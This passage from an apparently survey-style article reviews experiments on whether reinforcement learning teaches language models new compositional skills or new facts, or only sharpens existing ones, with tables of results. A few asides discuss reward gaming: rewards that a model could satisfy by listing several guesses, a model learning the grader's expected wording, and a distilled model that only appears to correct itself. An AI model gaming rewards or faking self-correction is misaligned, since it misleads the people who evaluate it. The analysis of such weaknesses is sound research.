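Rejection fine-tuning failed even though it used the same two-function problems and ran for six rounds, with new answers generated in each. It differs from reinforcement learning in several ways: the model learns nothing from wrong answers, the data is refreshed less often, and the learning rate in this experiment was much higher. The experiment shows that the combination of these differences matters, but not which of them is responsible.

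With more attempts per problem, the starting model closed the gap with the trained model at levels 1 and 2, much as base models do on ordinary benchmarks. At level 5, however, the trained model's lead grew from about 4 points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. The growth alone is weak evidence of new skill, because a lead on very hard problems grows at first whenever one model succeeds occasionally and the other almost never. The size of the lead after 1,024 attempts is better evidence, because a starting model that was merely unreliable should have begun to catch up by then.

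Reinforcement learning on pairs may have produced part of this gain by restoring an older ability to follow nested function calls. Llama's training data before the experiment must have included a great deal of code, where nested calls are common. The fine-tuning then used 116,000 examples that all ended after one function, which may have taught the model to stop there. Giving the original Llama the definitions of several functions and asking it to apply them in order would show how much of the ability it had from the start. Even if this explanation is right, the model ended up solving combinations of invented functions that it could not have memorised.

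### From strings to number puzzles

Yuan and colleagues tested whether the ability to combine would carry over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. For example, a player given 95, 14 and 18 can reach 99 as 95 + 18 − 14. They first fine-tuned one version of the model on both the single string functions and the simplest Countdown puzzles, then applied reinforcement learning to the string task only.

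On puzzles with three numbers, the model solved about 17% without reinforcement learning, about 20% after reinforcement learning on single string functions, and 35% after reinforcement learning that included pairs of functions. With four numbers, the model whose training included pairs solved about 6%, while the others stayed close to zero. So practice at combining string functions helped with an arithmetic puzzle, though the gain was much smaller with four numbers than with three.

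The transfer required fine-tuning on Countdown, and a model with only the string training failed completely. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a model needs the atomic skills of the new task before a general ability to combine skills can help. But Llama could already add and subtract small numbers, so it may have lacked something narrower than arithmetic. After so much training on strings, the model may no longer have written Countdown answers in a usable form. A few examples in the prompt could have tested this.

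### How better parts make a whole reachable

A model can also start solving long problems without learning anything about combination. If it gets each of n independent steps right with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability

$$P = p^n$$

If a base model gets each of ten steps right 30% of the time, its chance P of completing the whole task is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. It would need about 170,000 attempts on average to succeed once, and 1,000 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training triples the success rate on each step to 90%, P rises to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which is 59,049 times as high.

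Wang and colleagues count such a gain as a new ability. They tested this mechanism on four systems of symbols with made-up rules. In one, modelled on the rotors of an Enigma machine, letters stood for the numbers 0 to 25, and the model added two triples of letters position by position, starting again at A after Z. For example, A,C,Z combined with B,B,C gives B,D,B. The others involved movement along a coded number line, knitting instructions that cancel each other, and turns of a Rubik's cube.

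The researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO for 100 steps, only on problems with a single operation, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations. Among the problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60% on those problems. The trained models' accuracy on whole problems also correlated with the product of their accuracies on the separate steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

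The arithmetic therefore has some experimental support, but more than three-quarters of the previously failed problems did not reach the threshold. "Sharpening" may also understate the change in the single operations. The average reward started near zero and rose steeply, so the models may have been learning the notation and the expected form of an answer as well as becoming more reliable. Training also made some single operations worse, especially for Llama and Gemma, which is consistent with an objective that rewards average performance and has no term for preserving each skill.

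Single-step training helped here but failed with the string functions, probably because the longer string problems require more planning. A model can combine four elements under one rule by working from left to right, as it would in a sum. With nested functions, it has to work from the inside out and continue after each step. The formula applies only when the model attempts every step, so performing the first function perfectly doesn't help a model that stops there.

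### Where skills stayed separate

Results on mathematics problems were less encouraging. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built 40 generators of problems in areas such as algebra, geometry and combinatorics, about as hard as those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. In each test of whether the model could combine skills, they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two skills separately, then gave it problems that needed both.

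One pairing combined finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers with finding the roots of a polynomial. The combined problems required finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The answer in this example is x² + 1, because the polynomials factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4). Training did not improve performance on these combined problems.

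In most other pairings, the gain on the combined problem was small, around 6 points, even where the separate skills had improved far more. Accuracy on a problem about rotating polygons, for example, started at 13% and rose by nearly 70 points. Two pairings gained more, 7.5 and 15 points. When the researchers replaced one skill in those pairs with a neighbouring one, the gain shrank, and replacing both often removed it or turned it into a loss. The gain evidently depends a good deal on how closely the practised skills match the combined problem.

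Sun and colleagues also tested whether the model could find new strategies. They trained it on problems that a familiar method solves, then tested it on similar-looking ones where that method becomes impractically long. For example, one can count the five-letter words formed from three Cs, two As and two Ts case by case. For words of length n formed from three letters, with n − 1 copies of each, it is easier to subtract the impossible strings from the total. There are 3ⁿ strings, and only the three that repeat a single letter throughout are impossible, which leaves 3ⁿ − 3.

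On most problems of this type, accuracy stayed near zero after training. It rose by 10 points in one setting, but the model still used the old method on the easier cases. On matrix rank problems, training made the model better at the standard method and raised accuracy on familiar problems by 56 points, but accuracy fell by 30 points, from the base model's 70%, on unusual problems for which that method was unsuitable.

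The evidence from *OMEGA* was more favourable when the test problems were harder versions of the training problems. On a family of logic puzzles, accuracy started at 30% and rose by 61 points at the difficulty used in training and by 53 points one level higher. The gains on harder problems were smaller for greatest common divisors, where training on the two easiest levels raised accuracy on the third from 6% to 10% and left accuracy on the fifth at 3%.

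### When earlier training must already contain combinations

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) reached a similar conclusion about new strategies in *Select and Improve*, a study with tighter control over the model's methods. They used arithmetic in which numbers start again at 0 after 10, and gave each number a random code name. In some problems, the model was given a starting number and a list of operations and had to find the result. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. Working forwards suits the first kind of problem and working backwards suits the second, although either method can solve both.

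The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems with two to five steps. They varied whether the example solutions worked forwards, backwards or, at random, one way or the other. They then applied reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy in one attempt on problems with six to nine steps:

| Method in the example solutions | Before | After rewards on 2–5 steps | After rewards on 6–9 steps |
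|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The model that had seen both methods quickly learned which one to use for each problem, and it also got better at carrying out the method on longer problems. Models that had seen only one method improved only on the problems that suited it and never discovered the other. The difficulty of the training problems also mattered, because rewarding the single-method models on short problems made them slightly worse at long ones.

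In a further experiment, Krishnamurthy and colleagues chained whole problems together, so that the answer to one became an input to the next, and used reinforcement learning to train the model on chains of three to five problems. The model improved substantially if the earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two. Otherwise it didn't improve at all, although it could solve the individual problems. The researchers acknowledge that this is in tension with the results on string functions, where the fine-tuning had contained no combinations.

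### Why the experiments disagree

Setting the designs side by side removes much of the conflict:

| Experiment | Combinations in the fine-tuning | What reinforcement learning rewarded | Result on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, single functions | None | Single functions | Almost no gain |
| Yuan and colleagues, pairs | None | Pairs | Large gain, up to at least five functions |
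| Wang and colleagues | No fine-tuning stage | Single operations | Gain on 22.6% of the problems failed before |
| Sun and colleagues | No fine-tuning stage | Two skills, separately | Mostly small or no gain |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues, with chains | Two-part chains | Chains of three to five parts | Substantial gain |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues, without chains | None | Chains of three to five parts | No gain |

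*OMEGA* and the string experiment hardly disagree, because the model in *OMEGA* was never rewarded for combining skills. Its results match those of the string model trained on single functions. The combined problems in *OMEGA* also require more than applying one operation after another. Someone who can find common divisors of whole numbers and factor a polynomial still has to see that polynomials can have common divisors.

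The results for the string model trained on pairs still conflict with those for the arithmetic model that had seen no chains. The string model began reinforcement learning on pairs, the smallest possible combination. It could already solve these occasionally, so many groups of attempts contained a success to reinforce. The arithmetic model had to start with chains of at least three parts, each one or two steps long. If it almost never completed one, there were almost no successes to reinforce.

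Guessing would have made matters worse, because the arithmetic task has only 11 possible answers. A model that guesses is right 9% of the time, and a group of eight guesses includes at least one correct answer 53% of the time. Rewarding those lucky answers gives the model no information about how to link the parts. A string of letters is far harder to guess, so a correct answer to a two-function problem nearly always meant the model had applied both functions.

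Scale may also matter. The string experiment used reinforcement learning to train a model with 8 billion weights on 50,000 problems, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained one with 1.5 billion weights on 1,024. They also added a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, which Yuan and colleagues left out. The smaller model had also gone through up to 20 passes over the same 2,048 examples, which could have made its answers rigid.

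Models may even have needed earlier examples of combining skills in both experiments, if Llama's pre-training on code supplied them for nested functions. Giving the arithmetic model two-part chains as problems during reinforcement learning, instead of as worked examples beforehand, would separate some of these explanations. If the model then learned to solve longer chains, the obstacle was the size of the first step. If it still failed, it would seem much more likely that worked examples of combining skills are necessary.

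### New arrangements as well as longer chains

In most of these tests, a new combination is a longer problem, so a model could pass by repeating a familiar routine a few more times. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) distinguish repetition from new combinations by representing each Countdown solution as a tree, with operations at the branching points and numbers at the ends. The trees for 9 ÷ 3 + 1 and 8 ÷ 4 + 5 have the same shape and operations, so they count as one pattern, A ÷ B + C.

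Ordinary collections of Countdown puzzles contain far more simple sums than complicated expressions. A generator that builds random expressions can produce A + B + C + D in 120 ways and A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) in only one. The researchers therefore chose the pattern first and then the numbers, so that every pattern appeared about equally often.

They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on puzzles with three and four numbers. The models then solved between 68% and 75% of five-number puzzles, which they had never practised, at least once in 32 attempts, and between 41% and 45% of six-number puzzles. To test new arrangements, they removed A ÷ B + C and every four-number pattern built on it from the training data. The smallest model still learned to use the missing patterns. It learned the three-number pattern first and the four-number ones later, which suggests that it was building the longer patterns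 from the shorter one.

The base model could already write expressions of the missing types, but it very rarely produced them for puzzles where they gave the right answer, even with a sampling budget 512 times that of training. The model therefore mainly learned when each pattern is useful. This could reasonably be called a new skill if matching a method to a problem counts as one, but it is sharpening if all that counts is which expressions a model can write. Park and colleagues leave the question open because their results fit both views.

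Their trees also show that two problems of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. Puzzles that split into two equal halves were the easiest. The hardest had a single number on the left and a complicated expression on the right, as in 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24, where the model has to write "8 ÷" before the part that makes the division useful. When the smallest model gave four-number answers with division as the main operation, 88% of the balanced answers were correct, compared with 61% of the lopsided ones. For the largest model, the figures were 91% and 80%. A test made up of balanced problems would therefore overstate what training had taught.

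In *From Atomic to Composite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) used invented biographies to create questions that require combining a fact from the model's weights with one from the prompt. For example, a model might have learned that Anna works for Ben, read in the prompt that Ben lives in Oslo, and be asked where Anna's employer lives. Reinforcement learning improved answers to questions with unfamiliar combinations of relations, but only after supervised fine-tuning had taught the model to use each source separately. Supervised fine-tuning on the combined questions alone worked well for familiar combinations and poorly for new ones. Park and colleagues count this as a true test of composition because the new questions are not just longer.

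### Practising the whole or the parts

Rewards for combining skills do produce the separate skills, although rewards for separate skills often fail to produce combinations. He, Li and colleagues compared the two directions in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), using problems about data structures, the standard ways in which programs organise information. In an atomic problem, the model had to give the result of one operation. For example, inserting 4 at position 2 in the list [1, 2, 3], counting positions from 0, gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a compound problem, the model had to give the final state after a series of operations.

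The researchers mainly used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and repeated part of the experiment with OLMo and Llama models. They trained with GRPO on either atomic or compound problems of sizes 5 to 10, using the same number of steps for each, and tested on sizes up to 30. Training on atomic problems often improved accuracy on those problems but gave little or no gain on compound problems, particularly when insertions and deletions alternated. Training on compound problems improved accuracy on both types, and did about as well on atomic problems as training on atomic problems did.

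Training on compound tasks gave more practice than training on single operations, because each compound attempt contains many operations and the same number of training steps therefore covers far more of them. But the extra practice cannot fully explain the gap in results, which was widest on a task where practice should have mattered least. That task was building a segment tree, which summarises a list by repeatedly merging results from its parts. All models were already close to perfect on the single operations, yet the model trained on those operations still fell to near-zero accuracy on whole trees as the trees grew. The model trained on whole trees did much better, though its accuracy also declined sharply with size.

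He and colleagues point to two causes. Small errors accumulate over a sequence, and a sequence takes the model into intermediate states that isolated exercises may never include. GRPO adds a third cause. If a model performs each operation correctly 95% of the time, every attempt succeeds in 66% of groups of eight atomic attempts. All the advantages in those groups are zero, so the model learns nothing from them. A chain of ten such operations succeeds only 60% of the time, so about 98% of groups contain both successes and failures.

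Training on compound problems keeps improving a model's accuracy on single operations after single-operation problems have become too easy to learn from. Raising accuracy on each operation from 95% to 99% raises the success rate over 30 operations from 21% to 74%.

Supervised fine-tuning on step-by-step solutions generated by a program did well at the trained sizes but deteriorated faster than reinforcement learning at larger ones. This matches the comparison on string functions, although the supervised examples there came from the model itself.

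### How far the results reach

These experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine operations it already knows in ways it was never rewarded for, which is more than making familiar answers more frequent. The evidence that it can teach new operations or methods is much weaker. Sun and colleagues found almost none when they looked for them in mathematics, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues found none in arithmetic. These were short runs on small models, so they don't rule out such discoveries in much longer runs.

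A model used for real tasks in mathematics or programming has already been exposed to many of the basic skills and many examples of combining them. This makes the demanding preconditions of these experiments easier to meet than on invented tasks, but it also makes it harder to show that a combination is new. In subjects that pre-training covers thinly, Yuan and colleagues expect missing atomic skills to limit what practice in combining skills can achieve. They also acknowledge that real problems rarely divide into skills as neatly as their invented functions do.

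There is still little direct evidence from practical tasks. Preliminary results from He and colleagues suggest that their asymmetry also appears when models call software tools. Park and colleagues examined Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model that writes formal proofs for a program to check. After reinforcement learning, 29% of its proofs put most of the work in the later of two subtasks, compared with 35% of the examples used to fine-tune it beforehand. The difference is in the direction their Countdown results predict. But they had no access to the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning, so they used the fine-tuning examples as a proxy for its behaviour at that stage. The difference may therefore not come from reinforcement learning.

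Someone evaluating a real training run can use the logic of these experiments by testing each step of a task separately, giving the model the correct results of the earlier steps. Suppose a task has three steps and training raises accuracy on each from 50% to 90%. The product of the three accuracies rises from 12.5% to 73%, so a similar rise on the whole task requires no new ability to combine the steps. If accuracy on each step was 90% both before and after training, but success on the whole task rises from 5% to 60%, the model has learned to combine the steps, or at least to stop ending its attempts halfway.

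## Testing whether training adds facts or improves recall

Improved recall is fairly easy to test for because a fact, unlike a skill, does not carry over to new questions. If reinforcement learning makes a model better at stating facts that never came up in that training, the training cannot have supplied them. The model must have recalled them better, guessed better, or put its answers in a form that the checker is more likely to accept.

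Researchers have to remove overlaps between the training and test questions, including reworded ones, such as two versions of a question about the year the *Titanic* sank. To measure direct recall, they also have to forbid written reasoning. They can then count how often the base model answered each question correctly over many attempts, to see whether the gains are on facts it sometimes got right before training.

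### Recall without written reasoning

Wanli Yang and colleagues took all these precautions in *Beyond Reasoning*. They trained three models with GRPO on four question sets: TriviaQA (quiz questions), Natural Questions (real Google searches), PopQA (many obscure people and works) and SimpleQA (deliberately hard questions). A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored each answer 1 or 0 and accepted different wordings. The same model compared similar training and test questions, and the researchers dropped any test question that matched a training question in both subject and relation. This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions.

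The table shows the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly before and after reinforcement learning:

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.5 → 69.9 | 30.2 → 46.4 | 23.5 → 31.4 | 5.4 → 4.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 54.9 → 65.9 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 3.6 → 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.4 → 59.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 | 17.0 → 22.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

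The average relative gain over the twelve combinations is about 27%. On SimpleQA, two models got slightly worse and one got slightly better, and no score changed by more than 17 of the 2,192 questions. The gains were consistent on the other collections. Models also improved when the researchers trained them on one collection and tested them on another, except when SimpleQA was involved. A Qwen model with 72 billion weights rose from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the untrained models helped very little.

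Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers raised Qwen's score on Natural Questions only to 23.7%, but on PopQA it came within two points of reinforcement learning for all three models. PopQA's questions cover a limited number of relations, such as a film's genre or a person's occupation, so both methods may have taught the models which answers are common. That would raise the score without improving recall.

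The automatic grader probably inflated the gains somewhat. People checked 100 answers from before training and 100 from after, and accepted 56 and 64 of them, while the grader accepted 45 and 59. The grader never passed an answer that people rejected, which is good evidence that the models had not learned to exploit its mistakes. But it wrongly failed 11 answers from before training and only 5 from after, so it showed a gain of 14 points, compared with 8 under human grading. The sample is too small to correct the main results, but it suggests that part of the measured improvement came from answers that were easier to grade.

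### How close the base model already was

Wanli Yang and colleagues then looked at the test questions that each base model got wrong when it always picked the likeliest next token. They sampled 128 answers to each question from the base model, counted the correct ones, and checked whether the trained model now answered correctly. On Natural Questions, the results were:

| Correct answers in 128 attempts before training | Share of questions answered correctly after training |
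|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9 to 16 | About 52% |
| 65 or more | About 84% |

Training mostly helped with answers the base model already gave fairly often. The sampling curves are consistent with this. The trained model did as well with one or two attempts as the base model did with 16 or 32, and the gap between them was much smaller by 256 attempts.

Neither result alone proves that the base model had stored the facts. Some of the successes in 256 attempts will be lucky guesses, and part of the 6–13% could come from the trained model making different guesses that happen to be right. The separation of training and test facts is much stronger evidence, because the rewards contained no information about the test answers. Any test answer that the model knew after training, rather than guessed, must have been in its weights before.

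The researchers also tested which training questions produced the gain. They grouped questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions by the same count of correct answers in 128 attempts, then trained a separate model on an equal-sized sample from each group. Questions that the base model had never answered correctly made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the full gain. Training on questions with 3 to 64 correct answers produced 70%, and training on those with more than 64 produced 31%. These gains come from separate runs and overlap, so they do not show how much each group contributes when a model trains on all the data.

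The most useful questions were those the model never got right in 128 samples, possibly because training still produced a few correct answers to them. GRPO sampled five answers to each question in each of eight passes through the data, or 40 in all. If a model answers each of 1,800 questions correctly once in 1,000 attempts, most of those questions will show no correct answer in 128 samples, but training will produce about 72 correct answers across the whole set. Consistent with this, the average reward on these questions started near zero and climbed steadily. Training may have failed on SimpleQA because its facts are so obscure that even these rare correct answers were missing.

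### Finding medical codes by their place in a hierarchy

The medical code that a reasoning model found by working down from its chapter is one example from a larger comparison by Zhang and colleagues. They tested eight pairs of models, each with an ordinary instruction-following version and a reasoning version, on multiple-choice questions about medical codes. One prompt asked for the answer alone. A structured prompt told the model to recall the general category and parts of the code, then consider each option. These are some of the scores, in per cent, with the ordinary version first:

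| Pair | Answer only | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 37.9 and 48.2 | 46.9 and 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 54.1 and 77.8 | 71.7 and 79.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.6 and 79.4 | 78.5 and 77.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 69.9 and 90.5 | 87.5 and 91.1 |

The structured prompt contains no facts about the codes, so the ordinary models must already have had much of the information they failed to use. But the prompt may also have helped by making the models consider every option, which can let them eliminate bad ones without knowing the hierarchy well.

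Zhang and colleagues found further signs of a learned search procedure when they asked models to trace two patent codes up to their nearest shared category. DeepSeek-V3 recalled the shortest paths more accurately than R1, but R1 did better when the two paths totalled four or more steps, and its lead was largest at six. The test had only 20 questions at each total length.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two versions of a model often differ in other training too, as V3 and R1 do.

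The same caution applies to their comparison with distillation. A version of Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1 scored 37.5% on the medical codes when asked for the answer alone, about the same as the ordinary version and well below the reasoning version's 48.2%. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, the distilled model scored 38.0%, but the ordinary version rose to 47.5%. The researchers read 40 of the distilled model's wrong answers. In 80% of them, the model wrote words such as "wait" but never changed its first idea. In the rest, it moved between several answers and settled on a wrong one.

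Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation taught the model to look as if it were correcting itself without teaching it to search. Their observations fit that conclusion, but they read only the distilled model's failures, so they cannot tell how often the reasoning model fails in the same way.

### Training on rare facts and testing on common ones

A controlled experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives better evidence about reinforcement learning itself. For each PopQA question, they counted how often the subject and answer appeared near each other in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. They trained the model on 731 questions whose subject and answer never appeared together, as a stand-in for facts it had not seen, and tested it on 208 whose subject and answer appeared together more than 100 times. The model, Qwen3-8B, had failed every question in both sets in each of three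 runs. The two sets also asked about different relations, such as directors and authors in training and composers, fathers and capitals in testing.

Reinforcement learning on the rare facts raised accuracy on the common ones from 0% to 10.1%, or 21 correct answers. Supervised fine-tuning on the same training questions reached 0.96%, or two correct answers. With a larger Qwen model, reinforcement learning reached 7.1% and supervised fine-tuning reached 0.6%.

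The experiment shows that practice with one set of facts can improve recall of another, but the starting score of zero overstates the gain, because the researchers chose questions that the model had failed, and a model will usually get a few of those right on another try. Dolma is only a rough guide to Qwen's pre-training data. The model could also write up to 10,000 tokens per answer, so it may have learned to search its memory in writing without improving its direct recall.

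The reward adds another uncertainty. It gave full marks if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in the response, so a model could earn them by listing several candidate answers.

To find out which part of the training mattered, the researchers varied the source of the text, how often the model generated new attempts, and whether wrong answers counted against it:

| Training method | New attempts generated | Wrong answers penalised | Test questions correct, of 208 |
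|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on given answers | – | No | 2 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | Once, at the start | No | 5 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | For every batch | No | 20 |
| GRPO | Once, at the start | Yes | 7 |
| GRPO | Once per pass through the data | Yes | 16 |
| GRPO | Before every update | Yes | 21 |

Continually generating new attempts with the current model made the largest difference, raising the number of correct answers from rejection fine-tuning from 5 to 20. GRPO's penalties then added almost nothing.

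### Whether penalising wrong answers matters

Wanli Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that repeated rejection fine-tuning scored between 7 and 12 points below GRPO on Natural Questions. It reached 36.7% with Llama, 25.3% with OLMo and 27.0% with Qwen. The researchers attribute the gap to GRPO's use of wrong answers.

The two versions of rejection fine-tuning differed, however, in how often the model generated new answers. In *Beyond Reasoning*, it did so once per pass through the training questions, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' version it did so for every batch. Some of the gap that Wanli Yang and colleagues attribute to penalties may therefore come from training on older attempts.

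They also trained on one correct answer for every question the model had solved, so easy questions counted as much as hard ones. GRPO assigns an advantage of 0 when all five attempts at a question succeed, and +2 to a single success among five. Zhang and colleagues used only questions that the model had failed, so there were fewer easy ones to dominate the training.

The form of the answers may also matter. When an answer is just a name, the penalty falls on the wrong name, but if the model writes hundreds of tokens first, much of the penalty falls on reasoning that did no harm. Zhang and colleagues' test was also too small to rule out a useful effect, because the 95% confidence interval for GRPO's advantage over rejection fine-tuning ran from −3.9 to +4.8 percentage points. Running rejection fine-tuning on Natural Questions with fresh answers for every batch, and without the questions the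 model always gets right, would show how much the penalties contribute.

### Teaching a model to reason towards a fact

*SSRL* (2025) trains models to act as their own search engines by writing out facts stored in their weights. During this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to break questions into parts and reflect on its answers.

Melody Ma and John Hewitt tested a simpler method in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*. They first found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt slightly improved factual recall in reasoning models but did not reliably help with mathematics. They took this as a sign that the models were not yet reasoning about facts as well as they could. They then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on TriviaQA questions, letting it write out its reasoning and rewarding it for correct answers.

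The size of the gain depends heavily on how strictly one grades the answers. The strict measure required an exact match with a reference answer. For the looser measure, another model picked out a single answer from the response, so the trained model could not score by listing guesses. A program then checked whether that answer contained the reference answer.

| Test set | Exact match | Looser measure |
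|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% → 63.6% | 60.1% → 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% → 18.2% | 30.7% → 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 7.5% → 17.0% | 25.5% → 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 1.8% → 3.3% | 3.5% → 4.1% |

An exact match earned twice the reward of a longer response containing the answer, which encouraged the model to learn the expected wording. Counting every response that contains the answer therefore measures recall better than counting only exact matches. By that measure, the gains on the other collections were small, and the gain on SimpleQA could be due to chance. Rejection fine-tuning on attempts from the initial model helped less, reaching 63.8% on TriviaQA and 31.5% on Natural Questions.

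Zhang and colleagues object that this experiment does not distinguish better recall from exposure to the facts during training. The objection matters most for TriviaQA. In *Beyond Reasoning*, 10,000 training questions shared a fact with about 4.5% of the TriviaQA test questions, and Ma and Hewitt's run used about 40,000 training questions. The objection applies less to the gains on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, because those questions come from other sources.

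The reasoning did not become noticeably better. Its average length grew from 94 tokens to 107. When training had corrected a wrong answer, the model often just stated the right answer sooner. Ma and Hewitt suggest that the model may have learned to recognise when further thought is unnecessary.

### Rewarding a lucky guess

All of these experiments test for gains on facts outside the training set. To find facts that reinforcement learning has added, researchers have to test the facts that were rewarded during training. A model could learn such a fact by guessing it correctly and receiving a reward, though this is practical only when there are few plausible answers.

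Hou, An and colleagues (2026), in *From Memorization to Absorption*, tested reinforcement learning when correct guesses are scarce. They collected 776 documents containing facts that Qwen3-4B did not know, some from web pages newer than its training data. They used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on questions drawn from the documents, trained it further with plain GRPO, and then tested it without the documents. It answered 1.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 4.3% before any training.

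The rewards may have made the problem worse by giving partial credit for the right format and for words shared with the correct answer. GRPO could therefore reinforce one wrong answer over another even when every answer in the group was wrong.

Hou and colleagues then added the correct answer to each group as an extra trajectory, and accuracy reached 35.1%, compared with 14.1% for continued supervised fine-tuning on the same questions. Their method also changed how GRPO calculates advantages and removed clipping for the added answer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding it. LUFFY, another method that mixes in outside answers, reached 20.4%. In both methods, the new facts come from text that the model did not write, so the results show the value of supplying the answer but provide little evidence about learning from the model's own guesses.

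Some of the increase in rewards in *Beyond Reasoning* could come from learned guesses. The model began to correctly answer training questions that it had failed in all 128 attempts, but some of those answers were probably already in its weights, and the rewards alone cannot show which ones.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of rewarding a lucky guess. An experiment could do so by inventing 1,000 people and assigning each one of 20 professions at random. The base model could not know any of the answers, but 16 blind guesses about a person would include the right profession 56% of the time. If the model could state most of the professions after training, reinforcement learning would have added those facts.

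### Facts from documents and search results

Outside information can also enter an attempt through the prompt or a tool. In *SE-Bench*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model remembers such information once it is no longer available. They replaced the names of 268 functions in NumPy, a library for numerical programming, with meaningless words, so that the function for calculating a mean, for instance, became "kocito". The models could read the documentation while writing programs for training, but not during the test. Before training, Qwen3-8B solved none of the test problems without the documentation, even in 64 attempts.

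The researchers also varied whether the documentation stayed in the prompt when they adjusted the weights. These are Qwen3-8B's results on problems that required one function:

| Training on the model's own programs | Documentation in the prompt during weight updates | Solved without documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes | 0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | No | 39.6% |
| GRPO | Yes | 0% |
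| GRPO | No | 0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | No | 54.4% |

Training on a model's own attempts can therefore put new facts into its weights. The model took the names from the documentation and used them in its programs, and supervised fine-tuning stored them once the model could no longer look them up. The method also worked when the model wrote its own practice problems from the documentation, but accuracy was lower, at 22.5%.

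GRPO failed on the same kind of material. To find out why, Yuan, Jin and colleagues built a version of it that closely resembled supervised fine-tuning and scored 51.0%. Restoring GRPO's clipping reduced the score to zero, and so did restoring its advantages, which penalise wrong answers. They suggest that clipping prevents the large changes in probability that new names require, and that penalties erase weak memories before they become established.

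The explanation for clipping makes sense because, without the documentation, a meaningless name starts with a tiny probability. If clipping lets that probability grow by about a fifth in each round of attempts, raising it from one in a million to one in ten takes more than 60 rounds. The case against penalties is weaker, because that test combined them with a high learning rate and no clipping, so they could push probabilities down without limit. The researchers have not settled on a mechanism.

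GRPO after supervised fine-tuning mostly improved how the model used what it had already learned. In samples of 100 failed programs from before and after GRPO, the share of errors in which the model invented a method for the library's arrays fell from 37% to 10%. Errors in function names and inputs did not fall significantly. The model had learned to fall back on code it could write reliably, such as an explicit loop, but had not corrected what it had memorised wrongly.

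Results from models trained with search engines are harder to interpret. *MMSearch-R1* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to a model that could search for help with questions about images. After training, the model answered substantially more of these questions correctly without searching. The researchers attribute this to better use of knowledge already in its weights, but the model could also have stored some of what it found during training. In *R1-Searcher++* (2025), the trained model searched less often and was more accurate than the models it was compared with, which its developers describe as "dynamic knowledge acquisition". Fewer searches could equally mean that the model had become better at judging when it already knew the answer.

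To separate these explanations, researchers would need to record which facts the search engine returned during training. With search switched off, they would then ask both the base model and the trained model about those facts and about similar facts the search engine never returned. If the trained model improved equally on both sets, training would have improved its recall. A larger gain on the returned facts would be evidence that the model had stored them.

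## Finding what changed inside the model and its outputs

A benchmark score can measure how much a model improved without identifying the cause. After reinforcement learning, a model usually differs from its base model in many ways at once. Its answers may be longer and less varied, open with the same phrase, and include more checks of their own steps. Any of these differences could be a cause of the gain or a side effect. To find out, researchers introduce just one of them into the base model and measure how much of the gain it reproduces. They also compare the two models' weights and internal activity.

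The share of the gain that returns is the recovery rate:

$$R = \frac{m - b}{t - b}$$

Here b is the base model's score, t the trained model's, and m the base model's score with the one change. If training raises accuracy from 10% to 20% and the change alone raises it to 15%, the recovery rate is 50%.

### Borrowing a few of the trained model's tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Siyu Zhang, Yuquan Lu and colleagues (2026) used this approach on Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they trained with GRPO on competition mathematics, without supervised fine-tuning. They tested both models on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each, and removed duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 problems from the training data. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. It also doubled the average answer length from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens and raised the use of "Wait" from 0.3 to 5.7 times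 per answer.

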